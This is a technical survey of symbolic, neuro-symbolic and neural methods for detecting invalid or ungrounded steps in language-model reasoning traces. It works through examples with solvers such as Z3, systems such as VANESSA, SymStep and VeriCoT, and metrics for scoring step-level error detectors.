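# Detecting unsound steps in chain-of-thought reasoning: symbolic, neuro-symbolic and neural methods

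## What makes a reasoning step unsound, and how a detector is scored

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the series of steps that a large language model writes between a question and its answer. Writing out the steps tends to improve the answer and gives people something to check. Most evaluations still look only at the answer, but a model can reach a right answer through a step that does not follow or a premise that nobody gave it, and anyone who later relies on the reasoning will be relying on that mistake too. Researchers have therefore built tools that examine a trace step by step. These tools assess the written argument, not whether it shows how the model reached its answer, a distinction that *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) also draws.

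### A right answer from two bad steps

Suppose a model receives this invented text: everyone who has a key to the archive is a librarian or a caretaker; Mara has a key; Mara is not a caretaker. The question is whether Mara is a librarian. The answer is yes, and one step is enough to show it. The model writes two steps instead:

- Step 1: Everyone who has a key to the archive is a librarian or a caretaker. Mara has a key. Therefore Mara is a caretaker.
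- Step 2: Mara is a caretaker. Every caretaker is a librarian. Therefore Mara is a librarian.

Step 1 leaves two possibilities open, then picks the wrong one without giving a reason. Step 2 is a valid syllogism, but the model made up the rule about caretakers, and this second mistake happens to cancel the first.

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The task, from the GSM8K set of school-level word problems, was to find how much more likely it is to roll above 3 on a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The correct calculation is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The model counted two faces above 3 instead of three, and three pairs of even rolls instead of nine. It therefore calculated 1/3 − 1/12, which also equals 1/4.

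How often a solution with a right final answer contains a faulty step depends on the problem and the model. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics read solutions by the open Qwen and Llama models then available. They found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions with a right final answer on GSM8K and in 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions by the newer models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error.

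The argument for the answer itself failed in only two of those 24. The other errors were in abandoned or repaired lines of thought, in side remarks, or in numbers that did not affect the result. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how the parts of long traces depend on one another, reports a similar pattern in models trained to reason at length, where most erroneous steps never contribute to the final answer. In such models a faulty step is weak evidence of a wrong answer, so a detector may be good at finding faulty steps but bad at predicting whether the answer is right, or vice versa.

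### Valid, grounded and sound

The rest of the discussion uses definitions from *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2025). A trace is a sequence of steps s₁, …, sₘ. Each step consists of one or more premises p₁, …, pₙ and a conclusion c, and the last conclusion is the model's answer.

- A step is valid if its conclusion follows logically from its premises, whether or not these are true. In symbols: p₁, …, pₙ ⊢ c.
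- A step is grounded if each of its premises comes from the given text or is the conclusion of an earlier step.
- A step is sound if it is both valid and grounded, and a trace is sound if all its steps are.

In the archive example, Step 1 is grounded but invalid, while Step 2 is valid but ungrounded. "Mara is a caretaker" is false, but it counts as a grounded premise of Step 2 because Step 1 concluded it. Under the definition, a mistake counts only against the step where it occurs, not against later steps that build on it.

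Ling and colleagues, from whom Sadeddine and Suchanek took much of this, start with a wider set of premises. They call a step valid when it follows from the question, its context and all earlier steps together. They write V(s) = 1 for a valid step and 0 otherwise, and define the validity of the whole trace as V(s₁) ∧ … ∧ V(sₘ), so one invalid step makes the trace invalid. They then have the model list the smallest set of premises each step needs, and call it a grounding error when a step uses information outside that list. They also allow common knowledge, so a step may rely on November having 30 days although the question never mentions it. The stricter definition rejects that step, because the step is ungrounded if the fact is listed as a premise, and the conclusion does not follow if the fact is left out.

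"Sound" has a different meaning in logic textbooks, where an argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Here groundedness takes the place of truth. Given a text in which all pigs fly and Rosa is a pig, the step to "Rosa flies" is sound in the present sense and unsound in the textbook one. A true fact that the model brings in from outside, on the other hand, makes a step unsound here. The reason for the change is practical: a program can compare a premise with a text, but it has no list of everything that is true. (Logicians also call a proof system sound when its rules never prove anything that does not follow. That is a property of the rules, and it will matter for solvers.)

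### The refutation test

A solver is a program that decides by fixed rules whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To test whether a reasoning step is valid, the solver checks the premises together with the negation of the conclusion. If they cannot all be true, the conclusion follows, because it cannot be false when the premises are true. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) applies this test with Z3, a widely used solver.

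A three-line argument shows it at work. Let L stand for "Mara is a librarian" and C for "Mara is a caretaker".

1. Mara is a librarian or a caretaker: L ∨ C
2. Mara is not a caretaker: ¬C
3. Therefore Mara is a librarian: L

The solver receives L ∨ C, ¬C and the negated conclusion ¬L. Two letters allow four assignments of true and false:

| L | C | L ∨ C | ¬C | ¬L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false |
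| true | false | true | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | true | true |

No row has "true" in all of the last three columns. The set is unsatisfiable, and the argument is valid.

In this notation, the faulty Step 1 infers C from L ∨ C. The solver looks for a row in which L ∨ C and ¬C are both true, and finds one where L is true and C is false. This satisfying assignment is a counterexample. If Mara is a librarian but not a caretaker, the premise is true and the conclusion is false. Anyone can check this by substituting the values into the formulas. Real solvers do not write out all the rows, since the number of rows doubles with each new letter, but a counterexample means the same thing however the solver finds it.

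The test can pass unsound steps in two cases. It passes Step 2 because C, "if C then L" and ¬L cannot all be true, even though the rule is invented, so groundedness needs a separate check. The test also passes every conclusion when the premises contradict one another, because no assignment satisfies them, with or without the negated conclusion. A step that cited both "Mara is a caretaker" (from Step 1) and "Mara is not a caretaker" (from the text) would pass even if it concluded that the archive is on the Moon. Ansari and Liza therefore first check that the premises can be true together, and do not count a pass from inconsistent premises as a success.

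### Entailment is more than consistency

A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. A claim is consistent with a text if both can be true together, which is a weaker condition. For instance, "Mara has worked in the archive for ten years" is consistent with the example but not entailed by it.

A solver can tell the cases apart with two runs, one with the claim added to the text and one with its negation added. If only the negation is impossible, the text entails the claim. If only the claim is impossible, the text contradicts it. If both are possible, the text does neither, and if both are impossible, the text itself is inconsistent. In *VeriCoT* (2025), a language model translates steps into logic for Z3. The pipeline labels a step "contradiction" when the established formulas entail its negation, "ungrounded" when it cannot find premises in the text that would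 make the step follow, and "untranslatable" when it fails to turn the sentence into its logic.

Published scores do not always reflect this difference. Lee and Hockenmaier's (2025) survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found that some researchers call a step valid if earlier steps entail it, while others require only that it not contradict them. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) includes a score based on the weaker requirement. A neural classifier for natural language inference (the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral) estimates the probability that each pair of steps is contradictory, and the score is one minus the highest such probability. An unsupported step that contradicts no other step, such as Mara's ten years in the archive, would therefore score well.

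Checking for contradictions is still useful because, if the given text is consistent, a sound trace can never contradict it. A contradiction therefore proves that the reasoning went wrong at or before that point, though finding none is only weak evidence that the trace is sound.

### Five kinds of error

Five error types cover most of what the methods try to catch.

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
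|---|---|---|
| Invalid inference | The conclusion does not follow from the premises | Mara is a librarian or a caretaker, so she is a caretaker |
| Invented premise | A premise is neither in the text nor an earlier conclusion | Every caretaker is a librarian |
| Missing premise | The conclusion needs a statement that the step leaves out | Mara is a librarian or a caretaker, so she is a librarian |
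| Contradiction | A statement cannot be true together with the text or an earlier step | Mara is a caretaker |
| Calculation error | The arithmetic or algebra is wrong | The archive had 14 keys and lost 5, so 8 remain |

The types overlap. For example, "Mara is a caretaker" both results from an invalid inference and contradicts the text. A missing premise and a calculation error also make a step invalid, but they have their own rows because adding a sentence fixes a missing premise, while a calculation error needs a calculator. Other lists are longer. Golovneva and colleagues distinguish nine types, including bad grammar, repetition and redundancy, which make a trace less readable but leave its steps sound.

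Of the types of unsound step, researchers agree least about the missing premise. Ansari and Liza examined puzzle solutions written by people, in which every step cites its premises. Of the 1,305 steps that Z3 could check, 230 did not follow from the premises cited. When they gave Z3 all the puzzle's premises, 191 of the 230 did follow. In most of these steps, then, the writer had reached a conclusion that was true of the puzzle but had cited too few premises or the wrong ones. Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 by hand and traced 21 to bad human reasoning and 18 to faulty formulas, some of which came from the language model that translated the steps and some from the dataset.

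Benchmarks differ on whether a gap of this kind counts against a trace. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to treat missing conditions and missing justifications as errors. Yeadon and colleagues told their annotators not to mark a plausible claim as false just because its support is incomplete. Lee and Hockenmaier classify a skipped step under "coherence" and would still call the next step valid if it can eventually be deduced. The same trace can therefore be labelled faulty in one benchmark and error-free in another, regardless of the detector.

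Methods for finding these errors fall into three families. Rule-based methods use hand-written patterns to turn sentences into formulas, which a solver then checks. Neuro-symbolic methods use a neural model for part of the work, often the translation into logic, and a solver or proof assistant for the rest. Neural methods use a model to judge the step directly. This model can be an inference classifier, a process reward model (trained to score each step) or an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to say whether the step is correct).

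### Scoring the approvals

Researchers score a detector by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Sadeddine and Suchanek count approval as the positive outcome, so for validity, precision is the share of approved steps that are valid, and recall is the share of valid steps that the detector approves. Approving an invalid step (a false acceptance) lowers precision, and rejecting a valid one (a false alarm) lowers recall.

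Other researchers instead treat faulty reasoning as the positive class. Yeadon and colleagues, for example, report sensitivity, the share of faulty traces that a checker flags, and specificity, the share of clean traces that it does not flag. Their specificity corresponds to recall in Sadeddine and Suchanek's scheme. "High recall" can therefore mean that a checker accepts most sound reasoning in one paper and that it flags most faulty reasoning in another.

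Suppose a test has 100 valid and 50 invalid steps, and a checker accepts 26 of the valid steps and 1 of the invalid ones. Its precision is 26/27, or 0.96, and its recall is 0.26. It correctly rejects 49 of the 50 invalid steps (98%), but it also raises false alarms on 74% of the valid ones. Sadeddine and Suchanek measured similar values for a purely symbolic checker on one set of steps, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.26.

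To combine the two numbers they use F0.5, a weighted mean that favours precision, on the ground that approving an unsound step does more harm than rejecting a sound one:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

For the cautious checker this gives about 0.63. In the formula one false acceptance weighs as much as four false alarms. The 49 invalid steps that the checker rightly stopped appear nowhere in it, and this has an odd effect. Compare the cautious checker with a lenient one, which approves 90 valid and 25 invalid steps, and with a program that approves everything:

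| Checker | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Somers' D | Invalid steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 98% |
| Lenient | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Approves everything | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0% |

The program that checks nothing scores higher on F0.5 than the cautious checker. Two thirds of the steps in this test are valid, so approving every step gives a precision of 0.67. Precision depends on the proportion of valid to invalid steps. If the test had 500 invalid steps instead of 50, the cautious checker would let through about 10 of them at the same rate, and its precision would drop from 0.96 to 0.72.

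Somers' D compares every valid step with every invalid one. It is the number of pairs in which the valid step gets the better verdict, minus the number in which it gets the worse one, divided by the total number of pairs. The score runs from −1 to 1. A checker whose verdicts are unrelated to validity, such as one that approves every step, scores 0. The cautious checker approves 26 of 100 valid steps and 1 of 50 invalid ones. Of the 5,000 pairs, 26 × 49 = 1,274 are in the right order and 74 × 1 = 74 are in the wrong order, so its score is (1,274 − 74)/5,000 = 0.24. With yes-or-no verdicts, Somers' D equals the approval rate on valid steps minus the approval rate on invalid ones, here 0.26 − 0.02.

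Somers' D also works for graded scores, which is why Golovneva and colleagues chose it. They preferred it to Kendall's tau because ties between labels limit how high tau can go. In its basic form, tau divides by all pairs, including pairs of two valid steps, so even a perfect checker would score only 0.45 on the test above. However, Somers' D is not symmetric. Starting from the verdicts and measuring how well they separate valid from invalid steps gives the cautious checker a score of 0.36. Sadeddine and Suchanek do not specify the direction, so it is safest to compare their values only with one another.

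A good D does not provide a usable threshold either. Golovneva and colleagues found that, within a single dataset, their scores separated altered traces from unaltered ones well, but a threshold that suited one dataset would have flagged nearly all the traces in another, including the unaltered ones.

False alarms also accumulate over a trace, because a trace passes only if every step does. If a checker approves each valid step independently with probability 0.26 (its recall on valid steps), a sound ten-step trace passes about once in 700,000 attempts. At a recall of 0.90, about a third of such traces pass. A cautious checker is therefore most useful for certifying single steps and has very little use for clearing long traces.

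### Locating the first error

Another kind of test requires the detector to identify the first faulty step. Zheng and colleagues chose this task because it is hard to decide whether later steps are correct. If a model computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be flawless and still give a wrong result. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) likewise does not define correctness for logical steps that come after a wrong one. Sadeddine and Suchanek do label such steps, which is possible because they judge validity only by whether a step's conclusion follows from its premises.

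In ProcessBench the detector returns the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if it finds none. Zheng and colleagues compute its accuracy separately on faulty solutions, where only the exact step counts, and on correct ones. They call the harmonic mean of the two accuracies F1, though it isn't the usual F1 of precision and recall. A detector that finds the right step in half of the faulty solutions and returns −1 for 90% of the correct ones gets 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.64. One that always answers "no error" gets 0. The measure is still in use. A process reward model gives scores instead of a location, so its developers have to choose a cut-off. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error.

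Detecting that a trace contains an error is easier than locating the error. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models judge the physics solutions without seeing the correct answers. The models' balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, averaged 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. The models identified the exact first error in only 26% of the faulty traces.

Ambiguity in the labels explains some of that gap. In a pilot, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators gave the same result. They discarded about 30% of solutions, so their benchmark leaves out many cases on which experts disagree. Ambiguity does not explain the whole gap, though. On the 19 physics traces where the physicists and a separate panel of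 language models both chose the step marked in the final label, the eight judges still found that step only 38% of the time.

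## Checking steps with rules and solvers alone

VANESSA, a program that Sadeddine and Suchanek built to check single reasoning steps, is a real counterpart to the cautious checker in the scoring example. Its fully symbolic mode is rule-based, and no trained model judges what sentences mean. The difficulties are easier to see in an older, simpler checker.

### A parser for one small grammar

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) avoids most of the difficulty of reading English by generating the English from formulas. For each question in its dataset, ProntoQA, a program makes up a chain of categories, often with nonsense names such as "wumpus", and a small grammar turns each formula into a sentence.

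Because the grammar is so small, it also works in reverse. The parser reads a sentence by recursive descent: it starts from the pattern for a whole sentence and works down through the patterns for its parts until every word has a place. The result is a formula in first-order logic, which can express "every" as well as the "and", "or" and "not" of the earlier examples. "Every trainee is a caretaker" and "Trainees are caretakers" both become

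∀x (trainee(x) → caretaker(x))

or "for every x, if x is a trainee, then x is a caretaker".

The checker tries to prove each sentence of a trace in turn by working backwards from it. Suppose every trainee is a caretaker, every caretaker is a key holder, and Mara is a trainee. The model writes "Mara is a key holder".

1. The sentence is not in the text, and the checker has not proved it before.
2. The checker looks for a rule that ends in "key holder" and finds the one about caretakers. The new goal is "Mara is a caretaker".
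3. It looks for a rule that ends in "caretaker" and finds the one about trainees. The new goal is "Mara is a trainee".
4. That is in the text, so the proof is complete.

Each link applies modus ponens, which derives "a is a g" from "every f is a g" and "a is an f". The checker has only one other rule, which derives "every f is an h" from "every f is a g" and "every g is an h". Saparov and He added no more because they found no other kind of valid step in their traces.

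The step about Mara is valid, but they would class it as "non-atomic" because it skips the intermediate conclusion that she is a caretaker. The checker also catches invented premises without a separate test for groundedness. It has to prove every sentence in the trace, including the rules the model restates, so a made-up rule such as "every caretaker is a librarian" fails like a bad conclusion.

Saparov and He call a step "misleading" if it is valid but does not help prove the goal. For example, if the goal is to show that Mara is a key holder and the text also has a rule that caretakers wear grey, "Mara wears grey" follows but does not help. In their hardest problems about made-up categories, 93.2% of the steps by text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, were valid by modus ponens alone, and 5.9% were invalid. When a proof failed, its first departure from the reference proof was most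 often a misleading step, which a detector of unsound steps would not flag.

The checker counts any sentence it cannot parse as incorrect. This does little harm on ProntoQA, where the model has seen eight worked examples in the same style. But when Sadeddine and Suchanek ran the method on EntailmentBank, whose sentences are much more varied, it approved about 1% of the valid steps. The narrow grammar also doesn't prevent the method from approving invalid steps. Sadeddine and Suchanek tested it on simple synthetic steps from the ProofWriter dataset, some of which they had made faulty by inserting a "not", and 54% of the steps it approved were invalid.

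### From sentences to atoms

VANESSA must handle text that its developers did not write, so it first replaces pronouns with the names they stand for and then divides each sentence into nested phrases. Trained neural models do both, so the label "fully symbolic" applies only to the later steps. Sadeddine and Suchanek consider this kind of parsing close to perfect. But if "she" is replaced with the wrong name in "Mara gave Ines the key before she left", VANESSA could produce a valid proof about the wrong person.

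Hand-written patterns then split the sentence wherever its grammar shows a logical connection. For example, "Alex plays football and eats pasta" becomes two statements joined by "and". Other patterns handle relative clauses, "if", "neither … nor", and words such as "every" and "nobody". Some patterns also choose how to interpret a sentence. A plural without an article, followed by a verb in the simple present, counts as a universal statement, so "birds fly" becomes a rule about every bird. The target logic has no operator for "some".

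VANESSA treats each piece left after the splitting as an atom, a statement without internal structure. It keeps "Mara is a caretaker" as a single unit, whereas the ProntoQA parser would write caretaker(Mara), a property applied to a person.

Take a text with four sentences: every key holder is a librarian or a caretaker; every librarian works late; every caretaker works late; Mara is a key holder. The patterns produce:

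- X is a key holder ⇒ (X is a librarian ∨ X is a caretaker)
- X is a librarian ⇒ X works late
- X is a caretaker ⇒ X works late
- Mara is a key holder

VANESSA next removes the variables by making one copy of the step for each definite noun phrase in the input and replacing X with that phrase. Here the only candidate is Mara, so the first formula becomes "Mara is a key holder ⇒ (Mara is a librarian ∨ Mara is a caretaker)".

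In the fully symbolic mode, two atoms match only if their wording is identical. "Mara is a key holder" appears in both the rule and the fact, so the rule applies. If the text said "Mara holds a key" instead, the rule would not apply and VANESSA would reject a valid step. *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2026) shows that even a verb ending can prevent a match. Its example proof starts from a rule about what "they like". Filling in Lisa's name produces the atom "Lisa like chocolate", which does not match "Lisa likes chocolate". VANESSA's other mode uses a neural model to handle such differences in wording.

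Identical wording can also produce a false match. In one trace, Llama 3 wrote "not applicable" in place of both a premise and a conclusion. The splitting stage reduced each to an empty sentence, and VANESSA approved the step because the two were identical.

### A search from both ends

VANESSA looks for a proof in natural deduction instead of running the refutation test. In this system, which the logician Gerhard Gentzen devised in the 1930s, each logical connective has its own rules for building and using statements. VANESSA has eight such rules. It keeps a list of known facts and a list of goals, and works on both until the facts match the goals.

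Suppose a trace concludes from the four sentences above that Mara works late.

1. The goal is "Mara works late".
2. Working forwards, the search combines the rule about key holders with the fact that Mara is one. The new fact is "Mara is a librarian or Mara is a caretaker".
3. This fact leaves two cases, so the search tries to reach the goal from each. If Mara is a librarian, the rule about librarians gives "Mara works late". If she is a caretaker, the rule about caretakers gives the same result.
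4. Both cases reach the goal, so the step is valid.

The direction of each rule matters because some rules could run forever. For example, "Mara is a key holder" implies "Mara is a key holder or the archive is on the Moon", along with endlessly many similar statements. VANESSA applies the rule that adds an "or" only backwards, when an "or" statement is already among its goals. It applies the rule that derives B from "A or B" and "not A" only forwards.

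VANESSA rejects the step if nothing remains to try and the conclusion is still not among the facts. This rejection is less informative than one from a solver like Z3, which can supply a counterexample. The step may be invalid, or VANESSA may have missed a proof because two sentences differ in wording or its eight rules are too weak.

### Where logic and ordinary reasoning part

Sadeddine and Suchanek wrote their own proof rules because classical logic accepts steps that most people would reject. Some of these steps come from material implication, the convention that "if A then B" means "not A, or B". Under this convention, "if A then B" is true whenever B is true, regardless of A.

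Suppose a premise in the text is that the archive opens at nine, and the conclusion in the trace is "If Mara is a caretaker, the archive opens at nine." This conclusion passes the refutation test from the previous section because its negation, that Mara is a caretaker and the archive does not open at nine, contradicts the premise. A reader would object that Mara's job has nothing to do with the opening hours.

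In natural deduction, the usual way to prove "if A then B" is to assume A and derive B. VANESSA adds the condition that the proof must need the assumption. With Γ for the available statements, ⊢ for "proves" and ⊬ for "does not prove", the restricted rule is:

Γ ⊢ A ⇒ B, provided that Γ, A ⊢ B and Γ ⊬ B

Here B is "the archive opens at nine", which is already in Γ, so the condition Γ ⊬ B fails and the rule does not apply. The rule does apply when proving B requires the assumption. For example, given that every trainee is a caretaker and every caretaker is a key holder, VANESSA can prove "if Mara is a trainee, Mara is a key holder", because it could not prove that she is a key holder without assuming that she is a trainee.

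The other problem is that anything follows from contradictory premises, which logicians call explosion. Ansari and Liza check the premises beforehand, while VANESSA changes the rule for proving a negation. The usual way to prove "not A" is to assume A and derive a contradiction, but this works for any A if the premises already contradict each other.

Let the premises be "Mara is a caretaker" and "Mara is not a caretaker", and let the conclusion be that the archive does not have a roof. Assume that it has a roof. The premises supply a contradiction, so under the usual rule the assumption must be false, and the archive has no roof. The restricted rule reads:

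Γ ⊢ ¬A, provided that Γ, A ⊢ B and Γ, A ⊢ ¬B, and that Γ ⊬ B or Γ ⊬ ¬B

At least one half of the contradiction must therefore depend on the assumption. In the example, both halves are premises, so the contradiction does not justify rejecting the assumption.

A contradiction can also be used to prove any statement without the negation rule. "Mara is a caretaker" implies "Mara is a caretaker or the archive is on the Moon". Combined with "Mara is not a caretaker", this implies "The archive is on the Moon". Neither of the two restrictions blocks this proof. The obstacle is the direction of the search, since nothing prompts VANESSA to build that "or" statement when it is not among the goals.

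VANESSA's rules remain sound in the logicians' sense, because removing proofs from a sound system cannot make it unsound. But they are no longer complete, since some conclusions that follow in classical logic have no proof in VANESSA. Losing some of these conclusions is harmless, as with the step about Mara and the opening hours, but others are ones that people do accept. If the archive opens at nine regardless, it is reasonable to conclude that "if it rains, the archive opens at nine", but this step has the same form as the one about Mara, so VANESSA cannot prove it either.

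The published rules have another gap, unrelated to material implication or explosion. Suppose the archive is locked if the key is in the safe, and also locked if the key is not in the safe. A reader would conclude that the archive is locked, but proving it requires the principle that the key either is or is not in the safe, which none of the eight rules supplies.

The restrictions seem worthwhile on the steps that Sadeddine and Suchanek labelled. When they replaced their own solver with a conventional one, precision on the ProofWriter steps with inserted negations fell from 0.99 to 0.70. In both runs, Llama 3 decided which atoms entailed one another, and its mistakes could introduce contradictions. The comparison may therefore overstate how much the restrictions would help in the fully symbolic mode.

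### A table of remaining values

VANESSA loses many valid steps because it must first interpret free text. In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) remove that problem by having the language model write each claim in a fixed format, such as "DEDUCE: Alice, pet, Cat" or "DEDUCE: Alice, pet, NOT Cat". A program checks each claim before the model makes the next one.

SymStep is used mainly for logic-grid puzzles, in which every person has exactly one value of each attribute and no two people share a value. The checker is a constraint propagator that keeps a table with one cell for each person-attribute pair. Each cell lists the values that are still possible. At the start, every cell lists every value of its attribute.

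When the model assigns a value to a person, the propagator checks whether that person's cell contains the value. If it doesn't, the assignment is a contradiction. If it does, the propagator deletes all other values from the cell and deletes the assigned value from everyone else's cell. When the model rules out a value for a person, the propagator deletes only that value from the person's cell. If a cell becomes empty, the propagator reports a contradiction. If a cell is down to one value, the propagator treats that value as a new assignment and repeats the procedure. This chain of automatic updates is called a cascade.

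One of the puzzles has three people, three house colours (red, blue, green) and three pets (cat, dog, fish). Its clues include that Bob lives in the blue house and that the person in the red house has a cat. Under the published rules, four claims fill the table:

| Claim | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | any colour, any pet | any colour, any pet | any colour, any pet |
| Bob, colour, Blue | red or green, any pet | blue, any pet | red or green, any pet |
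| Carol, colour, Green | red, any pet | blue, any pet | green, any pet |
| Alice, pet, Cat | red, cat | blue, dog or fish | green, dog or fish |
| Carol, pet, Fish | red, cat | blue, dog | green, fish |

The model doesn't have to output that Alice's house is red or that Bob has the dog, because the propagator derives both values by cascade. If the model wrote after the second step that Alice's house was green, the propagator would reject the claim, because green is no longer in her cell.

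Usmanova and colleagues point out that the propagator checks only for consistency. Suppose that, right after placing Bob in the blue house, the model claims without any reason that Carol has the dog. Dog is still an option in Carol's cell, so the propagator accepts the claim and removes the dog from the other two cells. The claim is false, so if the model later works out correctly that Bob has the dog, the propagator rejects this as a contradiction.

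The published update rules check a claim against the table, not the clues, so a claim can pass even if it contradicts the text. For example, the model's first claim could put Bob in the red house, contradicting the clue that his house is blue. The claim would pass because every cell in the table still contains all its options at that point.

The rules also miss some contradictions within the table. Suppose the model's steps rule out the dog for Alice, then for Bob, then for Carol. Each of them still has two possible pets, so no cell is empty and the propagator accepts all three steps, although somebody must have the dog. It would detect the contradiction only when a later step about pets triggered a cascade. A rule that each value must keep at least one possible owner would catch it immediately.

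The full system, SymStep+G, adds guidance. After each accepted claim, the program points the model to the undecided cell with the fewest remaining values and lists them. To separate the effect of guidance from that of checking, Usmanova and colleagues ran Anthropic's model Claude Haiku three times on six puzzles:

| Set-up | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 0% |
| Verification alone | 72% |
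| Guidance alone | 100% |
| Both | 100% |

With verification alone, the model failed by repeating itself without making progress, not by contradicting itself. With guidance, it made no contradictory claims, so the experiment provides a good deal of evidence about keeping a model on course but very little about detecting errors. In the "guidance alone" condition, the propagator still updated the table in the background to produce the hints, but it did not report contradictions to the model.

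The hints may also reveal more than the published rules allow. In a transcript of the puzzle above, the model's output gives Alice the red house, and the program returns a list of her possible pets that contains only "Cat". Under the published rules, a claim about colour does not change any cell for pets, and it is a clue that links the red house to the cat. Either the program uses the clues in a way the description omits, or the transcript does not reproduce the program's real output. If such hints appeared in the experiment, some of the success of guidance would come from inferences made by the program instead of the model.

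The main benchmark has only 14 puzzles. Haiku solved all 14 with SymStep+G, 12 with verification but no guidance, and none with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. On 35 small puzzles from the public ZebraLogicBench, SymStep+G solved 34 and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting solved none, not even those with two houses.

Haiku's baseline scores of zero on two-house puzzles are low enough that a fault in extracting the answers would be worth ruling out. Usmanova and colleagues calibrated their extraction program for Haiku's shorter answers, and it could not handle the longer format of a second model, Claude Sonnet. They say that Sonnet's baseline figures need re-evaluation. The fault did not affect SymStep, which takes its answers directly from the table.

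The method also depends on the structure of the problem. Usmanova and colleagues tried it on 35 algebra questions, which have no grid of people and values to narrow down. Haiku answered 89% correctly with ordinary chain of thought, 89% with SymStep+G, and 66% with verification alone.

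## Translating each step into logic with a language model

VANESSA rejects valid steps when two phrases for the same thing become different atoms, and SymStep needs a trace in a fixed format. A large language model can avoid both problems, since it can read free text and write "Mara holds a key" and "Mara is a key holder" as the same formula. In the most common neuro-symbolic design, a language model therefore writes the formulas and a solver decides what follows from them. The solver is as reliable as before, but its verdict may now be wrong if the model mistranslates a step.

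### From answering questions to checking steps

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses this design to answer questions. A language model translates the premises and a proposed conclusion into first-order logic, and the theorem prover Prover9 returns "true", "false" or "uncertain", or an error if a formula is malformed. Because the translation varies between attempts, *LINC* translates each problem ten times and takes the most common verdict.

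GPT-4 with the prover correctly answered 98.3% of the questions on ProofWriter, whose short sentences are generated by a program. On FOLIO, whose problems were written by experts in more natural English, it scored 72.5%, compared with 75.3% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gains depended on the prover, since models that wrote the formulas and then derived the conclusions without it did no better than when they answered directly.

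LINC has no trace to check, because the prover does the reasoning. To check a trace, a pipeline must translate every step, keep each symbol's meaning fixed across steps, and find any unstated premises. *VeriCoT*, which Feng, Weir and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a pipeline that does all three.

### How VeriCoT handles a step

VeriCoT works through the trace in order and keeps a list of established formulas. The list starts empty, so it does not contain even the question or the source text. Each step then goes through up to four stages:

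1. Translation: The language model receives the step and the vocabulary so far, meaning the symbols it declared for earlier steps, each with a short explanation. It writes a formula in SMT-LIB, an input language for solvers such as Z3, with these symbols only. If they cannot express some part of the step, another prompt asks for new symbols and the model tries again. After three such rounds VeriCoT gives up and labels the step "untranslatable".
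2. Contradiction check: Z3 tests whether the established formulas entail the negation of the new one. If they do, the step is a "contradiction" and its formula stays off the list.
3. Entailment check: Z3 tests whether the established formulas entail the new one. If they do, the step passes and its formula joins the list.
4. Premise generation: If the list neither contradicts nor entails the step, the model proposes statements, from the text or from common knowledge, that would make the step follow. It translates them, and VeriCoT discards any that contradict the list. If the remaining premises and the list together entail the step, it passes. Otherwise it is "ungrounded".

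An LLM judge can then review the generated premises. It decides whether the source document supports each premise from the text and whether each premise from common knowledge is acceptable in the context. VeriCoT is therefore more lenient than Sadeddine and Suchanek's definition of groundedness. For example, a step that relies on November having 30 days can pass, with that fact stated as a premise.

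The shared vocabulary lets Z3 connect one step with another. It also makes the model less likely to declare two unrelated symbols for the same relation, but this can still happen. In one published example about channels in cell membranes, the model declares a symbol for "the molecule can enter through the channel" and later another for "the channel is permeable to the molecule".

### Charlie's age

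The main example in *VeriCoT* is a four-step trace about whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. He was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and a document gives the rule that children qualify if they are under 21 and live with a parent.

The first step restates the question:

F₁: birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie)

The list is still empty, so nothing entails F₁. The model then finds the same statement in the question and adds it as premise P₁, so the step passes.

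The second step is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023":

F₂: age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

Nothing on the list connects ages with birth years. The model supplies the connection from common knowledge:

P₂: ∀x, y. age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

In words, a person's age in a given year is at most that year minus the year of birth. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, F₁ and P₂ together entail F₂.

The third step is that a child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies:

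F₃: ∀x. (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y. LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x)

The model adds the document's rule as P₃, which is the same formula with "< 21" in place of "≤ 18". Everyone who is at most 18 is under 21, so P₃ entails F₃. The fourth step, Qualifies(charlie), follows from the list without any new premise, and VeriCoT approves the trace.

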